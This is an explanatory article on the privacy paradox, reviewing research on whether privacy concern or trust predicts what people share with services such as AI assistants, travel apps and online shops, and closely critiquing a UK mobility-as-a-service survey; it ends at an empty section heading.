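# The privacy paradox and AI assistants: whether concern or trust predicts what people share

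## What is the privacy paradox, and how would one test for it?

The privacy paradox is the claim that people's stated concern about their personal data does not match, or does not predict, what they disclose. People tell survey researchers that they worry about companies collecting their data, then hand it over, often in return for something small. Researchers have looked for this pattern in online shopping, loyalty cards, social networks and phone apps since the early 2000s, and more recently in general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Someone asking an assistant for help may describe an illness, a debt or a quarrel at work, and the company that runs the assistant may keep the conversation, train later models on it, or let staff read it.

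*Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (Kokolakis, 2015), a review of 51 articles, points out that proof of a privacy paradox would encourage companies to collect more data and weaken the case for privacy laws, which governments justify by citing public concern. Trust offers another explanation for sharing, since people may disclose information because they believe the company, or the authorities overseeing it, will prevent misuse. Testing whether concern or trust explains sharing requires fairly exact definitions, because researchers have tested quite different things under the name "privacy paradox".

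### Where the phrase came from

An early use of the term comes from Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol. *Studying the Internet Experience* (Brown, 2001) reports interviews with about a dozen internet users from around the south-west of England. Several complained of "Big Brother" and of companies tracking them, yet all but one had a store loyalty card, which lets a shop record what its customer buys. Brown called this something of a privacy paradox and suggested several explanations. People may feel they have little control over their details online, or they may think a list of groceries too trivial to protect. They may also feel that a reasonable person *ought* to sound worried, much as some voters hide their real preference from pollsters. If that feeling accounts for part of the concern people state, later surveys should find only a weak link between concern and behaviour. Brown doubted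 that methods relying on what people say they do could settle the matter.

The term "privacy paradox" spread through work on young people's use of social networks and then, as Kokolakis recounts, through an experiment by Norberg and colleagues (2007) in which students disclosed more than they had said they would. Some writers also use it for the tension between personalised services and privacy, which is a different subject.

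### What the terms mean

*Privacy concern* is how worried a person says they are about the collection and use of their data. Researchers usually score it by averaging how strongly people agree with a set of statements. A common set is the Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns scale, which includes items on matters such as discomfort when online companies ask for personal information. In *Is it a concern or a preference?*, Colnago, Cranor and colleagues (2022) showed 69 statements of this kind to American survey participants and asked what each one described. Participants often read statements written to measure concern as expressions of preference, and no statement captured only one idea. Someone who agrees with "I want control over my data," for example, may not be worried about how it is used, so a high score does not always mean high concern.

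*Willingness to share* is what people say they would disclose, and *disclosure* is the act of giving personal information to a service. Surveys mostly measure willingness. In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, for instance, Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) described a fictitious sleep app to 240 people and asked how willing they were, from 1 to 7, to give it 14 pieces of information, ranging from demographic details to sexual activity. The participants did not actually give the app any information. Kokolakis objects that such studies miss an essential part of the paradox, since people often fail to act on their intentions.

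*Protective behaviour* covers the steps users take to limit data use, such as deleting their history or switching off training on their conversations. The same person can tell an assistant about a diagnosis and delete the chat an hour later, so protective behaviour is not the opposite of disclosure. People who seem unworried about privacy also protect themselves. Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023), in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, asked 255 Americans about privacy-protecting behaviours that other participants had listed. The vast majority, including many who later gave dismissive answers about privacy, reported doing most of the ones they saw. Some had acted for reasons other than privacy. Others may say they are unworried because they have already protected themselves.

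Studies need to distinguish two kinds of trust. *Trust in the provider* is the belief that the company running a service will handle personal data as it promises. *Trust in regulators* is the belief that public authorities will make companies handle personal data properly. People can have one without the other. For example, someone may doubt a company but still share data because they are confident that the law would punish misuse. Rosenberger and colleagues measured neither kind. They asked whether AI systems in general are reliable and predictable, which has little to do with how a company later handles the data.

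### Three claims under one name

*The Perfect Storm* (Williams, Nurse and Creese, 2018) describes the privacy paradox as people claiming to value privacy while appearing not to act accordingly. At least three separate claims fit that description.

A *gap in levels* means that many worried people still disclose information or fail to protect themselves. Two percentages from one survey are enough to establish it. Kokolakis cites a survey by Acquisti and Grossklags in which about 89% of respondents were moderately or very concerned about privacy, while more than 21% had given out their social security number for discounts or better services. About 11% were unconcerned, so at least a tenth of the sample must have been concerned and still given out the number.

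A *failure of prediction* is the stronger claim that people's level of concern does not correlate with what they disclose. Kokolakis lists several studies of social networks that found little or no such correlation. Testing for this failure requires comparing what people with different levels of concern disclose.

A *reversal* means that people disclose more than they said they would. To test for one, a researcher asks people what they would share, then later gives them the chance to share it. The researcher compares their disclosure with their stated willingness, and need not measure their concern about privacy.

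An invented example shows how different these claims are. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 800 say they are concerned about privacy and 200 are unconcerned. If 480 of the concerned users and 180 of the unconcerned users tell the service about their health, the sharing rates are 60% and 90%. Concern therefore predicts sharing, with a correlation of about −0.25. There is still a gap between stated concern and behavior, since 73% of the people who shared had said they were concerned. Reported alone, that 73% would look like strong evidence of a paradox, but most sharers are concerned simply because most users are.

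The table sets that population beside two others, also invented.

| Population of 1,000 | Concerned users who share | Unconcerned users who share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 480 of 800 (60%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | −0.25 |
| Same number of sharers, spread evenly | 528 of 800 (66%) | 132 of 200 (66%) | 0 |
| Almost everyone concerned | 570 of 950 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | −0.13 |

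In the second row, concern does not predict sharing at all, though the number of sharers is the same as in the first. The third row shows how surveys in which nearly all respondents are worried can mislead readers. Each group behaves exactly as in the first row, but the correlation falls by almost half because there are so few unconcerned people to compare with.

The table can't show whether there was a reversal, because nobody asked these users beforehand what they would share. If each user had said how many facts they would share and then shared two more, everyone would have disclosed more than they said, but the correlation between the stated and actual numbers would still be 1.

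Scholars disagree about whether the privacy paradox exists partly because they use the word "paradox" differently. In their work on the reverse paradox, Colnago and colleagues note that it can mean a real contradiction or only an apparent one. A scholar who can explain the gap between attitudes and behaviour may therefore conclude that there is no paradox, while another scholar looking at the same gap concludes that there is. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) takes the first position. Solove describes one camp that treats behaviour as the true measure of how much people value privacy, and often concludes that there should be less regulation, and another that replies that biases and manipulation distort behaviour. Solove argues that both camps are wrong to compare behaviour with attitudes, because the behaviour in these studies is a decision about a specific risk, and a general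 attitude to privacy does not measure the same thing.

That argument works well against drawing conclusions from a gap in levels. It is weaker against a failure of prediction, since we would still learn something if general worry had no bearing on particular choices. It hardly applies to a reversal, where people say what they would do with particular items and then do something else with the same items.

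### How to read the numbers

A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means that higher scores on one measure go with neither higher nor lower scores on the other, on average, and a negative value means that as one rises the other tends to fall. Psychologists commonly call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. These labels can mislead, since the −0.25 in the example falls short of medium but stands for a difference of 30 percentage points.

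The *share of variance explained*, written R², is the proportion of the variation in people's sharing that the predictors account for. With a single predictor it is the square of the correlation, so in the example concern explains about 6% of the variance in sharing. Both descriptions of the data are correct, but a writer who wants concern to look unimportant will quote the 6%.

Researchers usually compare concern and trust by fitting a *regression*, an equation that predicts the outcome from several variables at once. Each coefficient is the change in the predicted outcome when one predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Raw coefficients are hard to compare because they depend on the units of each scale. A *standardised coefficient* expresses both changes in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). In the example, moving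 from unconcerned to concerned lowers the chance of sharing by 0.30. The standard deviations are 0.40 for concern and 0.474 for sharing, so the standardised coefficient is −0.30 × 0.40 / 0.474, or about −0.25. This equals the correlation, as it always does with one predictor.

A regression that includes both concern and trust can understate how much concern affects sharing. Suppose concern makes people distrust a company, and distrust makes them share less. The regression could then give concern a coefficient near zero, even though concern caused the distrust. The statement "trust predicts sharing and concern does not" may be true of the regression but misleading about why people shared less.

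In the sleep-app experiment, Rosenberger and colleagues told some participants that a human expert would process their data, others that a transparent AI system would, and others that an opaque one would. With the transparent system, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more willingness to share. The figure was 0.20 with the opaque system and close to zero with the human expert, as expected when no AI processes the data. The equation containing trust in AI explained 11.3% of the variance, compared with 3.0% for the one containing privacy concern.

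Concern had no statistically significant effect in any group, but it may still have had some effect. For participants with the human expert, its coefficient was −0.09 with a standard error of 0.14, which gives a rough 95% range of −0.37 to 0.19 (two standard errors either way). That range is consistent with no relationship or a modest negative one. Average willingness was about 5.9 out of 7, which left little room for it to rise.

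### Why a single survey cannot show what causes what

Rosenberger and colleagues randomly assigned the type of data processor, but they measured trust rather than manipulating it, and they did so after participants had read about the processor. The link between trust and willingness to share is therefore still a correlation. Trust may lead people to share, sharing may lead people to trust, or a third factor such as age or technical skill may drive both.

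Brown's interviews give a reason to think that sharing may lower concern. One shopper was "very frightened" of buying online at first and expected strangers' bills to appear on her cards, but she never had a problem. Brown's interpretation was that uneventful experience lowers people's judgement of the risk. A single survey taken later would record such a person as unworried and willing to share, making it look as if low concern had led to the sharing. Trust can also grow with use, because people who depend on a service have a motive to think well of it. *Un-Paradoxing Privacy*, by Knowles and Conchie, studies how people explain staying with services that conflict with their stated privacy preferences, and its subtitle refers to "hopeful trust".

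Following the same people over time lets researchers test whether someone shares less when they are more worried *than usual*, which removes fixed differences between people. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2021), in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, did this and found that people shared slightly less at such times, though higher concern had no detectable effect on sharing six months later. This design still cannot rule out outside events, such as a data breach in the news, that change both worry and behaviour. The cleanest test is to change the risk, the recipient or the safeguards at random and observe what people disclose. Few studies do all of this, and many experiments only ask people what they would do.

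### Two theories of why people share

The *privacy calculus* is the theory that before disclosing, people weigh the privacy risks against the *perceived benefit*, which is how useful or convenient they expect a service to be. On this account, the 480 concerned sharers in the example saw a risk and judged the help worth it. Trust makes the expected risk smaller. The theory predicts that among people who expect the same benefit, those who see more risk will share less. Studies that fail to find this may have mismatched measures, for example by asking about worry over strangers and then counting what people tell a company. *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, a review of 119 privacy calculus studies published between 2018 and 2023, reports that measures of privacy risk and disclosure were mismatched in 66% of the studies with non-significant results, compared with 32% of those with significant ones.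 A harder objection is that people cannot weigh risks they do not know about. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, a law review article, attributes seemingly paradoxical choices to uncertainty about risk that is built into the situation, and argues that they are consistent with incomplete information. The theory also becomes circular if the only sign of a large benefit is that the person shared, because it can then explain any choice.

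Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Five things describe the flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor everything but would be furious if the notes were sold to an advertiser is being consistent, because the recipient and the terms have changed. On this view, a question about privacy "in general" should predict any particular disclosure badly, because it averages over settings that people treat separately. A better test would hold the information fixed and vary who receives it and what they may do with it. The norms for AI assistants are still unsettled. A user may describe a symptom as they would to a doctor, while the provider receives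 the message under terms of service that allow training on conversations.

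## What had research found before AI assistants?

The best-known evidence for the privacy paradox comes from Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007), who ran two studies with students, each in two phases. They first asked the students how willing they were to disclose specific pieces of information. Twelve weeks later, as Williams and colleagues recount, they had market researchers ask for the same information. The students disclosed far more than they had said they would for every type of information, including identifying and financial details.

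According to Kokolakis, Norberg and colleagues expected students in the second study to be influenced by their sense of risk when saying what they would disclose, and by trust when actually disclosing it. They found support for the link between risk and intention but none for the link between trust and behaviour. This weakens the case that trust explains sharing, although failing to find a link among students does not rule out a modest one. The result also suggests that the reversal may occur because people think about risk when a questionnaire invites them to, and much less when someone is waiting for an answer. But the two phases may have differed in other ways, such as how much the students wanted to help the person asking.

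### Real choices and small prices

Spiekermann and colleagues (2001) tested whether worried people hold back more than unworried ones. They gave participants a privacy questionnaire, then sent them to an online shop where an animated sales assistant asked questions, including how photogenic they were. Participants answered most of the questions, even the very personal ones. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* lists this study among those in which people with high and low concern disclosed the same amount.

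Price matters as well. Beresford and colleagues (2012) had people choose between two nearly identical online shops selling DVDs. One asked buyers for their income and date of birth, the other for their favourite colour and year of birth. Almost everyone bought from the more intrusive shop when it was one euro cheaper, and people bought from the two shops equally often when the prices were the same. Kokolakis reports that 75% said afterwards that they had a strong interest in data protection. The equal-price result is more surprising, because anyone who put even a small value on keeping their income private should have chosen the less intrusive shop, unless they didn't notice the difference or saw no risk in telling a DVD shop what they earn.

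Buyers seem to behave differently when they can easily see what each seller does with their data. Kokolakis describes a shopping experiment by Tsai and colleagues (2011), who showed compact privacy information next to search results and found that people bought from shops with medium or high protection. Egelman and colleagues (2012) found that privacy-conscious smartphone users would pay $1.50 on top of a $0.49 price when choosing among similar apps, but only if they saw side by side the permissions each app requested.

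Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, tested the effects of small efforts and rewards on a larger scale, in a field experiment they first wrote up in 2017. They ran it during a rollout of digital wallets, software for holding digital currency, to thousands of MIT students. They listed the wallets in random order, and the small effort of looking past the first options changed which wallet students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. A small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Students also gave up data after reading reassuring but irrelevant information. Giving them more information about the privacy trade-offs did not make them more likely to follow their stated preferences.

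The random ordering makes this good evidence that convenience causes people to choose differently. The students all attended one technical university, so the size of the effects may differ for other people. The finding about irrelevant reassurance matters most for the question of trust, because if people share more when something sounds safe, a company can increase sharing without protecting data better.

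### Changing the privacy risk, or the reassurance

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021), in *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, varied the privacy risk of a fictional companion robot called MIMO. They gave 292 people in the United States the same account of what the robot could do, then randomly assigned each person one of two further descriptions. In one, the robot complied with American and European privacy law, had protective default settings and stored data securely on the device. In the other, it broke those laws, was switched on by default, ran extra analyses on users' voices and had worse security.

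People who read about the invasive robot scored 0.65 points lower on a five-point scale of intended use, after adjusting for demographics, trust in the robot, general opinion of robots and the views of people around them. In standardised terms, the invasive description (−0.25) mattered about as much as trust in the robot (0.22), and other people's views mattered about twice as much (0.47).

The coefficient probably understates the privacy effect, because Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux measured trust after people had read about the robot, and learning that a robot breaks the law is likely to make people trust it less.

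An earlier survey by the same researchers asked about social robots in general and found no significant relationship between privacy concern and intended use. The relationship appeared when people considered a particular robot. However, these participants only said what they would do, and they had just read two paragraphs that drew attention to privacy, which few shoppers do. An LSE blog post on research into privacy choices suggests that privacy seals and notices may affect stated intentions more than actual choices.

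Herbert, Marschin and colleagues (2021), in *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?*, tried to change people's trust and privacy awareness, then recorded what they disclosed. They gave 227 students at Ulm University in Germany an online survey about their health, habits, personality and mood, and counted how often each student chose "no answer". One group also answered questions about privacy, which the researchers hoped would make them more cautious. A second group read that their data would be stored securely and saw an on-screen bar indicating that their answers were being encrypted. A third group received both treatments and a fourth received neither.

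The students refused an average of 1.35 questions in the awareness group, 1.32 in the trust group, 0.82 in the group that received both treatments and 0.88 in the control group. If the treatments had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.332). Students who saw only the reassurance refused to give personal details, such as age and birthplace, significantly more often than students who received both treatments. If privacy questions made people cautious, one would expect the opposite.

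Students rarely refused to answer, so the treatments had little room to change refusal rates. Across 28 of the questions, students chose "no answer" 101 times out of a possible 6,356, or 1.6%. Height had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, while only one student refused to say whether they drank alcohol regularly. Most were psychology students taking part in their own university's research, and 154 of them received course credit. Another 305 people registered but left before giving consent, so the more reluctant may already have left. The questions meant to check the treatments asked how honest and comfortable students had been, not whether they believed the message about encryption. The experiment therefore shows that reassurance adds little when people already trust the recipient, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when the recipient is a company they have doubts about.

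### How strongly concern goes with sharing

Single studies are often too small to settle whether concern predicts disclosure. Baruh and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 166 studies, covering more than 75,000 people in 34 countries, in a meta-analysis. Using 37 studies, they found a correlation of −0.13 between privacy concern and sharing information, with a 95% range of −0.18 to −0.07. If half of all people were concerned and half shared, that correlation would mean that 43.5% of concerned people shared, compared with 56.5% of unconcerned people. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux note that concern had a stronger link with intentions to share than with sharing itself, and that the paradox did seem to hold on social networks.

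A correlation this small is easy to miss. Dienlin and colleagues, whose German panel study followed the same people over time, calculated that a study needs 762 participants to detect it 95% of the time. The median study in the meta-analysis had 300, and a study of that size would miss the correlation about four times in ten. We should therefore expect many studies to report no correlation even if there is one.

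*A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users* (Yu and colleagues, 2020) combined 104 studies with 42,256 participants and found an even weaker correlation of −0.06. In its statistical model, concern reduced people's intention to disclose but had no significant effect on what they disclosed, while perceived risk reduced both. Yu and colleagues concluded that the paradox exists. Dienlin and Sun, in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, reject that conclusion, partly because it relies only on the direct effect of concern on behaviour and leaves out any effect concern has by lowering people's intentions to share.

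Three times between May 2014 and May 2015, the German panel's 1,403 members reported how often they disclosed ten kinds of information online. The table shows the panel's results beside the pooled ones.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation or standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Baruh and colleagues | Concern and sharing, 37 studies | −0.13 |
| Yu and colleagues | Concern and sharing, pooled | −0.06 |
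| German panel | Whether people more worried than others share less | −0.09 |
| German panel | Whether a person shares less when more worried than usual | −0.10 |
| German panel | Whether higher worry lowers sharing six months later | 0.01 |
| German panel | Whether people who think sharing is sensible share more | 0.66 |

In all three estimates, people who are more concerned about privacy share slightly less, so the strict claim that concern predicts nothing is probably false. But small correlations deserve some suspicion because, as Dienlin and colleagues acknowledge, almost all psychological measures are slightly related to one another. Their participants also reported their own behaviour, which people often remember badly. The correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variance in sharing.

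Newer work has not settled the question. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns* (Luu and Harrison, 2026) reviewed 305 papers and identified 24 proposed causes of privacy concern but only 7 consequences, so researchers seem to have studied the causes of concern more than its effects. *The influence of privacy concern on AI adoption* (Thompson and Mullins, 2025) reports a stronger correlation of −0.32, but between privacy concern and adopting AI rather than disclosing things to it.

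### Why concern and sharing come apart

These correlations fit well with Solove's objection to comparing general attitudes with particular decisions. In the German panel, Dienlin and colleagues also asked whether people thought it sensible to disclose each of the same ten kinds of information. This specific attitude explained about 44% of the differences between people in how much they shared. According to Peng and colleagues, Masur (2023) analysed data in many different ways and found that how researchers measured concern accounted for about 55% of the variation in the results. Questions closely matched to the behaviour gave stronger and more consistent effects. The two robot studies by Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux fit the same pattern.

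Part of that 0.66 may be rationalisation, since people who already share a lot have a reason to call sharing sensible. The correlation between attitude and sharing fell to 0.15 when the panel's researchers looked at changes within a person. Norberg's reversal is harder for Solove to explain, although he does object to experiments that ignore the context of a decision, and a request from a market researcher is a different context from a questionnaire. If that difference explains the reversal, even a question about a specific item predicts disclosure badly unless it also describes who will ask for it and why.

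The privacy calculus, the idea that people weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks, fits the robot experiment, where both the privacy description and people's opinion of robots affected intended use. It can also explain why shoppers reveal their income to save a euro, if they value that information very little. It has more trouble explaining shoppers' choices when prices were equal, because there was no benefit to weigh. People also seem to lack a stable value for privacy. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* describes an experiment in which people wanted 5.47 times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. The usual ratio for other goods is 2.92.

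People may share because they don't know what happens to their data. In a study of Snackbot, a workplace robot, most participants did not understand what data it collected, and some did not realise it could sense things behind it. The shopping experiments by Tsai and Egelman support this explanation, since clearer information led people to choose more protection. The MIT experiment counts against it, because information about the trade-offs did not help students follow their preferences. Timing may explain some of the difference. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Adjerid and colleagues in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and a decision could lead people to make less private choices.

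Disclosure usually brings a benefit now and a possible harm later, and Acquisti (2004) argued that people are biased towards the present, giving too much weight to the immediate benefit. Ignacio Cofone tested this in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*. People who know they are prone to temptation should be willing to pay to commit themselves in advance, as someone might leave their credit cards at home before going to a casino. But people who are unsure about the risks should pay to keep their options open until they know more.

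Cofone offered 357 Americans a choice of Starbucks vouchers. One was worth $7, but anyone who took it would have their name and favourite drink published on a website. The other was worth $5, and nothing would be published. Participants could decide immediately or wait a week for details about the website, and all the vouchers arrived at the same time. Waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1 for one group, while deciding immediately did so for another. In a control group, the vouchers kept their full value either way.

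When waiting cost a dollar, 17 of 118 people (14%) still waited. When deciding early cost a dollar, 12 of 120 (10%) paid it to lock in the private voucher. Cofone concludes that uncertainty explains privacy choices better than temptation does. But the two shares differ by only about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about the same size, so this comparison alone is weak support for that conclusion. Another 35 people in the second group paid a dollar to lock in the voucher that published their details, which did not protect them from temptation. They probably wanted to get the decision over with, and some of the 12 may have wanted the same.

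There is therefore little sign that people were guarding against temptation. But some may have been prone to it without knowing, and Cofone accepts that such people would not pay to commit themselves. The stakes were also deliberately trivial. Whether the problem is temptation or uncertainty still matters for policy, because Cofone recommends nudges and default rules for temptation, but clearer information and a right to change one's mind for uncertainty.

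People may also share out of resignation, because they believe companies will get their data whatever they do. Kokolakis notes that Acquisti made a version of this argument, that even committed privacy advocates may not bother with strict protection if they doubt it will be worthwhile.

Surveys give this explanation some support. In a 2015 University of Pennsylvania survey, 84% of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, and 91% disagreed that giving up data was a fair trade for discounts. A 2019 Pew survey, which Cofone cites, found that 81% of respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Herbert and colleagues cite a German survey in which 87% of people used online services without full confidence that the services complied with data protection law. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people share because they have judged it worthwhile,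 and the German figure is also hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing requires trust. But none of these surveys shows that the people who felt most powerless shared the most.

Resignation explains the experiments less well. Someone who thinks protection is futile should not give up money for it, yet 30 of the 119 people in Cofone's control group immediately took a voucher worth $2 less to keep their name and favourite drink off a website. The DVD buyers who ignored the less intrusive shop could easily have revealed less. In both cases people could protect themselves without giving up the product. Resignation may matter more where people can refuse only by going without a service they need.

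## What did the transport study find, and did trust explain intended use?

Few of the researchers discussed so far measured concern and trust in the same people and compared how well each predicted their choices. Heering, Yuan and Li (2023) did so in *The Impact of Privacy and Security Attitudes and Concerns of Travellers*, which looked at mobility-as-a-service (MaaS), a single app for planning, booking and paying for several kinds of transport, such as trains, taxis and hired bikes. They surveyed 320 people in the United Kingdom. Concern about personal data did not predict whether people intended to use such an app, but trust in websites did, weakly. Heering, Yuan and Li (2025) analysed the same answers again in *Do Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Affect Travellers' Willingness to Use*. When they added the benefits people expected from the app, trust no longer predicted intended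 use either.

### What the survey asked

Heering and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average participant was about 40 years old and took 17 minutes to finish. Participants answered the privacy questions before they read anything about the app, rating each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Seven statements covered attitudes to websites collecting identifying information. Another 18 covered worries about commercial websites, such as companies selling data or failing to keep intruders out, and participants then rated the same 18 worries about government websites. Four statements measured trust in each kind of website, including whether it would keep its promises about personal information.

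The questionnaire opens with the University of Kent's *Information for Participants*, then introduces MaaS in a few short paragraphs. Participants read that they could plan journeys, buy tickets in the app and choose monthly packages combining, for example, trains and bike hire. The description does not mention what data the app would collect.

A real MaaS app collects a lot of personal data. *A Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Security and Privacy Risks in MaaS* (Belen-Saglam, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Cottrill's analysis of Whim, an app that launched in the West Midlands in 2018. Its privacy policy covered payment details, street addresses, the start and end of each trip, favourite locations and, for car bookings, details such as a driving licence. Other researchers in the review warn that movement data can reveal illnesses. Participants who did not think of this had little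 reason to connect their worries about data with the app.

Heering and colleagues measured the outcome, intended use, by averaging participants' ratings of three statements, including one about whether they expected to use the service when it became available. The mean was 4.67, slightly on the willing side of neutral.

### Concern did not predict intended use, but trust did

Participants were fairly worried, with an average concern of 5.48 out of 7 for commercial websites and 4.25 for government ones. But more worried people were about as willing to use the app as less worried people. The three concern scores correlated with intended use at −0.03, −0.06 and −0.07, and none was statistically significant.

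With 320 people, each of these estimates has a margin of error of about ±0.11, so all three are compatible with the correlation of −0.13 in the meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues. The survey is good evidence against a strong link between general concern and intended use, but only weak evidence against a small one.

Trust in commercial websites correlated with intended use at 0.24, and trust in government websites at 0.18. These correlations are small too, but the difference between the trust and concern correlations is probably not due to chance. For commercial websites, a standard test for comparing two correlations from the same sample, applied to the published figures, gives a t-value of about 3.4. A value above 2 would be unusual by chance. The value for government websites is about 2.1, so that difference is much less certain.

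These simple correlations already include any effect concern has by making people less trusting. Heering and colleagues still argue that concern matters indirectly. They suggest that trust can stand in for concern, since people with little technical knowledge may find it easier to judge whether they trust a website than how risky it is. More worried people did trust commercial websites less, but the correlation was −0.36, so the two scores share only about 13% of their variance and trust mostly reflects something other than worry.

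Some of the difference may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Participants rated concern, trust and intended use on the same agreement scale. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on all three, which would strengthen the positive correlation between trust and intended use and push any negative correlation between concern and intended use towards zero.

Heering and colleagues expected people who had heard more news about data misuse to be less willing to use the app, but they were slightly more willing (0.15). The researchers suggest that people who are keen on technology both read more of this news and like new apps. When they added participants' ratings of how innovative the app was, the coefficient for news fell to 0.08 and was no longer significant, which fits that explanation. They also predicted exposure to news from intended use, and treated the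 resulting coefficient of 0.15 as further support. With a single predictor, the standardised coefficient is the same in both directions, so this result adds no evidence.

The table shows the main scores, with standardised coefficients for the two regressions.

| Score | Correlation with intended use | Regression without benefits | Regression with benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to collection of identifying data | −0.06 | not included | not included |
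| Concern, commercial websites | −0.03 | not included | not included |
| Concern, government websites | −0.07 | not included | not included |
| Trust, commercial websites | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Trust, government websites | 0.18 | 0.10 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Heard news of data misuse | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Convenience of a single app | 0.65 | not included | 0.28 |
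| Innovativeness | 0.65 | not included | 0.22 |
| Flexibility | 0.65 | not included | 0.22 |
| Sustainability | 0.52 | not included | 0.13 |
| Variance explained | | 9.5% | 55.8% |

In the regression without benefits, each extra point of trust in commercial websites went with about 0.23 more points of intended use on the seven-point scale. Trust in government websites added little, because people who trust one kind of website tend to trust the other (a correlation of 0.52). The 2023 paper's abstract nevertheless credits trust in both. Trust in government websites also differs from trust in regulators, since someone may think the tax office looks after its records well and still doubt that anyone is policing companies.

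This regression explained 9.5% of the variance, but some of that is due to news about misuse. Trust in commercial websites explained about 6% on its own.

### Why trust faded when benefits entered the model

For the 2025 paper, Heering and colleagues added five expected benefits and one travel worry, the distance to stops and stations, to their model of intended use. The variance explained rose from 9.5% to 55.8%, and the coefficient for trust in commercial websites fell from 0.21 to 0.03. In a separate analysis, convenience, innovativeness, flexibility and sustainability explained 55.6% without trust. Trust in websites therefore added almost nothing to the prediction of intended use once the model included what people expected to gain.

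Trust could still increase intended use by making people expect more from an app. Someone who doubts that companies keep their promises about data may also doubt that the tickets will work or that the live travel updates will be accurate. The regression would miss this effect because it compares people who expect the same benefit, so it cannot show that trust does not matter.

The same numbers could arise even if trust has no effect. People who like new technology may both trust websites more and see more benefits in a new app. Trust would then predict intended use only because it reflects that enthusiasm, and a company would not gain users by earning more trust.

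Heering and colleagues thought it unlikely that the benefit scores had absorbed the effect of trust, because the variance inflation factors, which show how well the other predictors in a regression predict a given one, were all below 3. However, a value of 3 means that the other predictors account for two-thirds of its variance, so substantial absorption is possible even below 3. The published figures suggest that it happened. Multiplying each benefit's coefficient by its correlation with trust in commercial websites and adding the results gives about 0.23, nearly all of the original correlation of 0.24 between that trust and intended use.

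The researchers' own structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions together, also suggests that trust is linked to intended use through perceived benefits. The model combined trust in commercial and government websites into one score. Trust predicted perceived benefits with a coefficient of 0.427, and perceived benefits predicted intended use with a coefficient of 0.808, giving an indirect effect of about 0.35 (0.427 × 0.808). The direct path from trust to intended use was −0.088 and not significant. The two paths add up to about 0.26, so trust predicts intended use about as well as it did before benefits entered the analysis.

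The model assumes, without testing it, that trust comes first. Participants rated their trust in websites before they read about the app, so liking the app can hardly have made them more trusting. But liking technology in general could have raised both scores. Some evidence for this is that, of the five benefits, innovativeness correlated most strongly with trust in commercial websites (0.33).

The wording of the benefit questions is also a problem. Participants rated how far they agreed that "The MaaS offering is interesting to me because of" its convenience, its flexibility and so on. A committed driver who thought the app was convenient for other people but had no interest in it would have to disagree with every statement. The answers therefore partly repeat the question about intended use, which participants had answered on the page before. This probably makes benefits look more important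 than they are, and makes it harder for trust or anything else to improve the prediction.

Heering and colleagues also tried to test the privacy calculus, by predicting intended use from perceived benefits, perceived barriers and the combination of the two. The coefficient for benefits was large (0.73) and the one for barriers was close to zero (−0.006), which the researchers read as closer to the privacy paradox than to the calculus. But the barriers were practical, such as the cost of the service and the time and discomfort of changing between kinds of transport. None was a privacy risk, so the analysis did not test the calculus. The questionnaire also included four statements about the risks of giving personal information to commercial websites, which could have provided a test, but neither paper analyses the answers.

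### What the survey cannot show about sharing

Heering and colleagues link their result to the privacy paradox, which concerns what people disclose, but their survey measured whether people intended to use a service and did not involve anyone sharing data. Someone could intend to use a travel app and refuse to share their location, or say they would use it and never install it. The result shows only that general worry about websites did not predict interest in an app when nobody had explained what data it would require.

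Participants also rated their trust in websites in general, not in a transport operator. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, but argue that few people in the UK knew about MaaS, so asking how much they trusted it would have seemed contrived. They add that any such app would have a commercial or government operator, and that trust in familiar websites can carry over to new services.

That defence is reasonable, but general questions probably make the link with a particular app look weaker than it is, since the German panel found much stronger results for specific attitudes. Participants also rated their concern for websites in general, so the mismatch may explain why both links were weak, but it does not explain why the link was stronger for trust than for concern.

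The averages show that many people were interested in the app without having much trust. Mean trust in commercial websites was 3.79, just below the middle of the scale, while mean intended use was above it. Garroussi (2025), a review of 32 studies of data privacy in MaaS, treats trust in service providers as essential for adoption, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. In the British survey, trust made people at most somewhat more willing to use the app.

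### Transport studies that came closer to a real service

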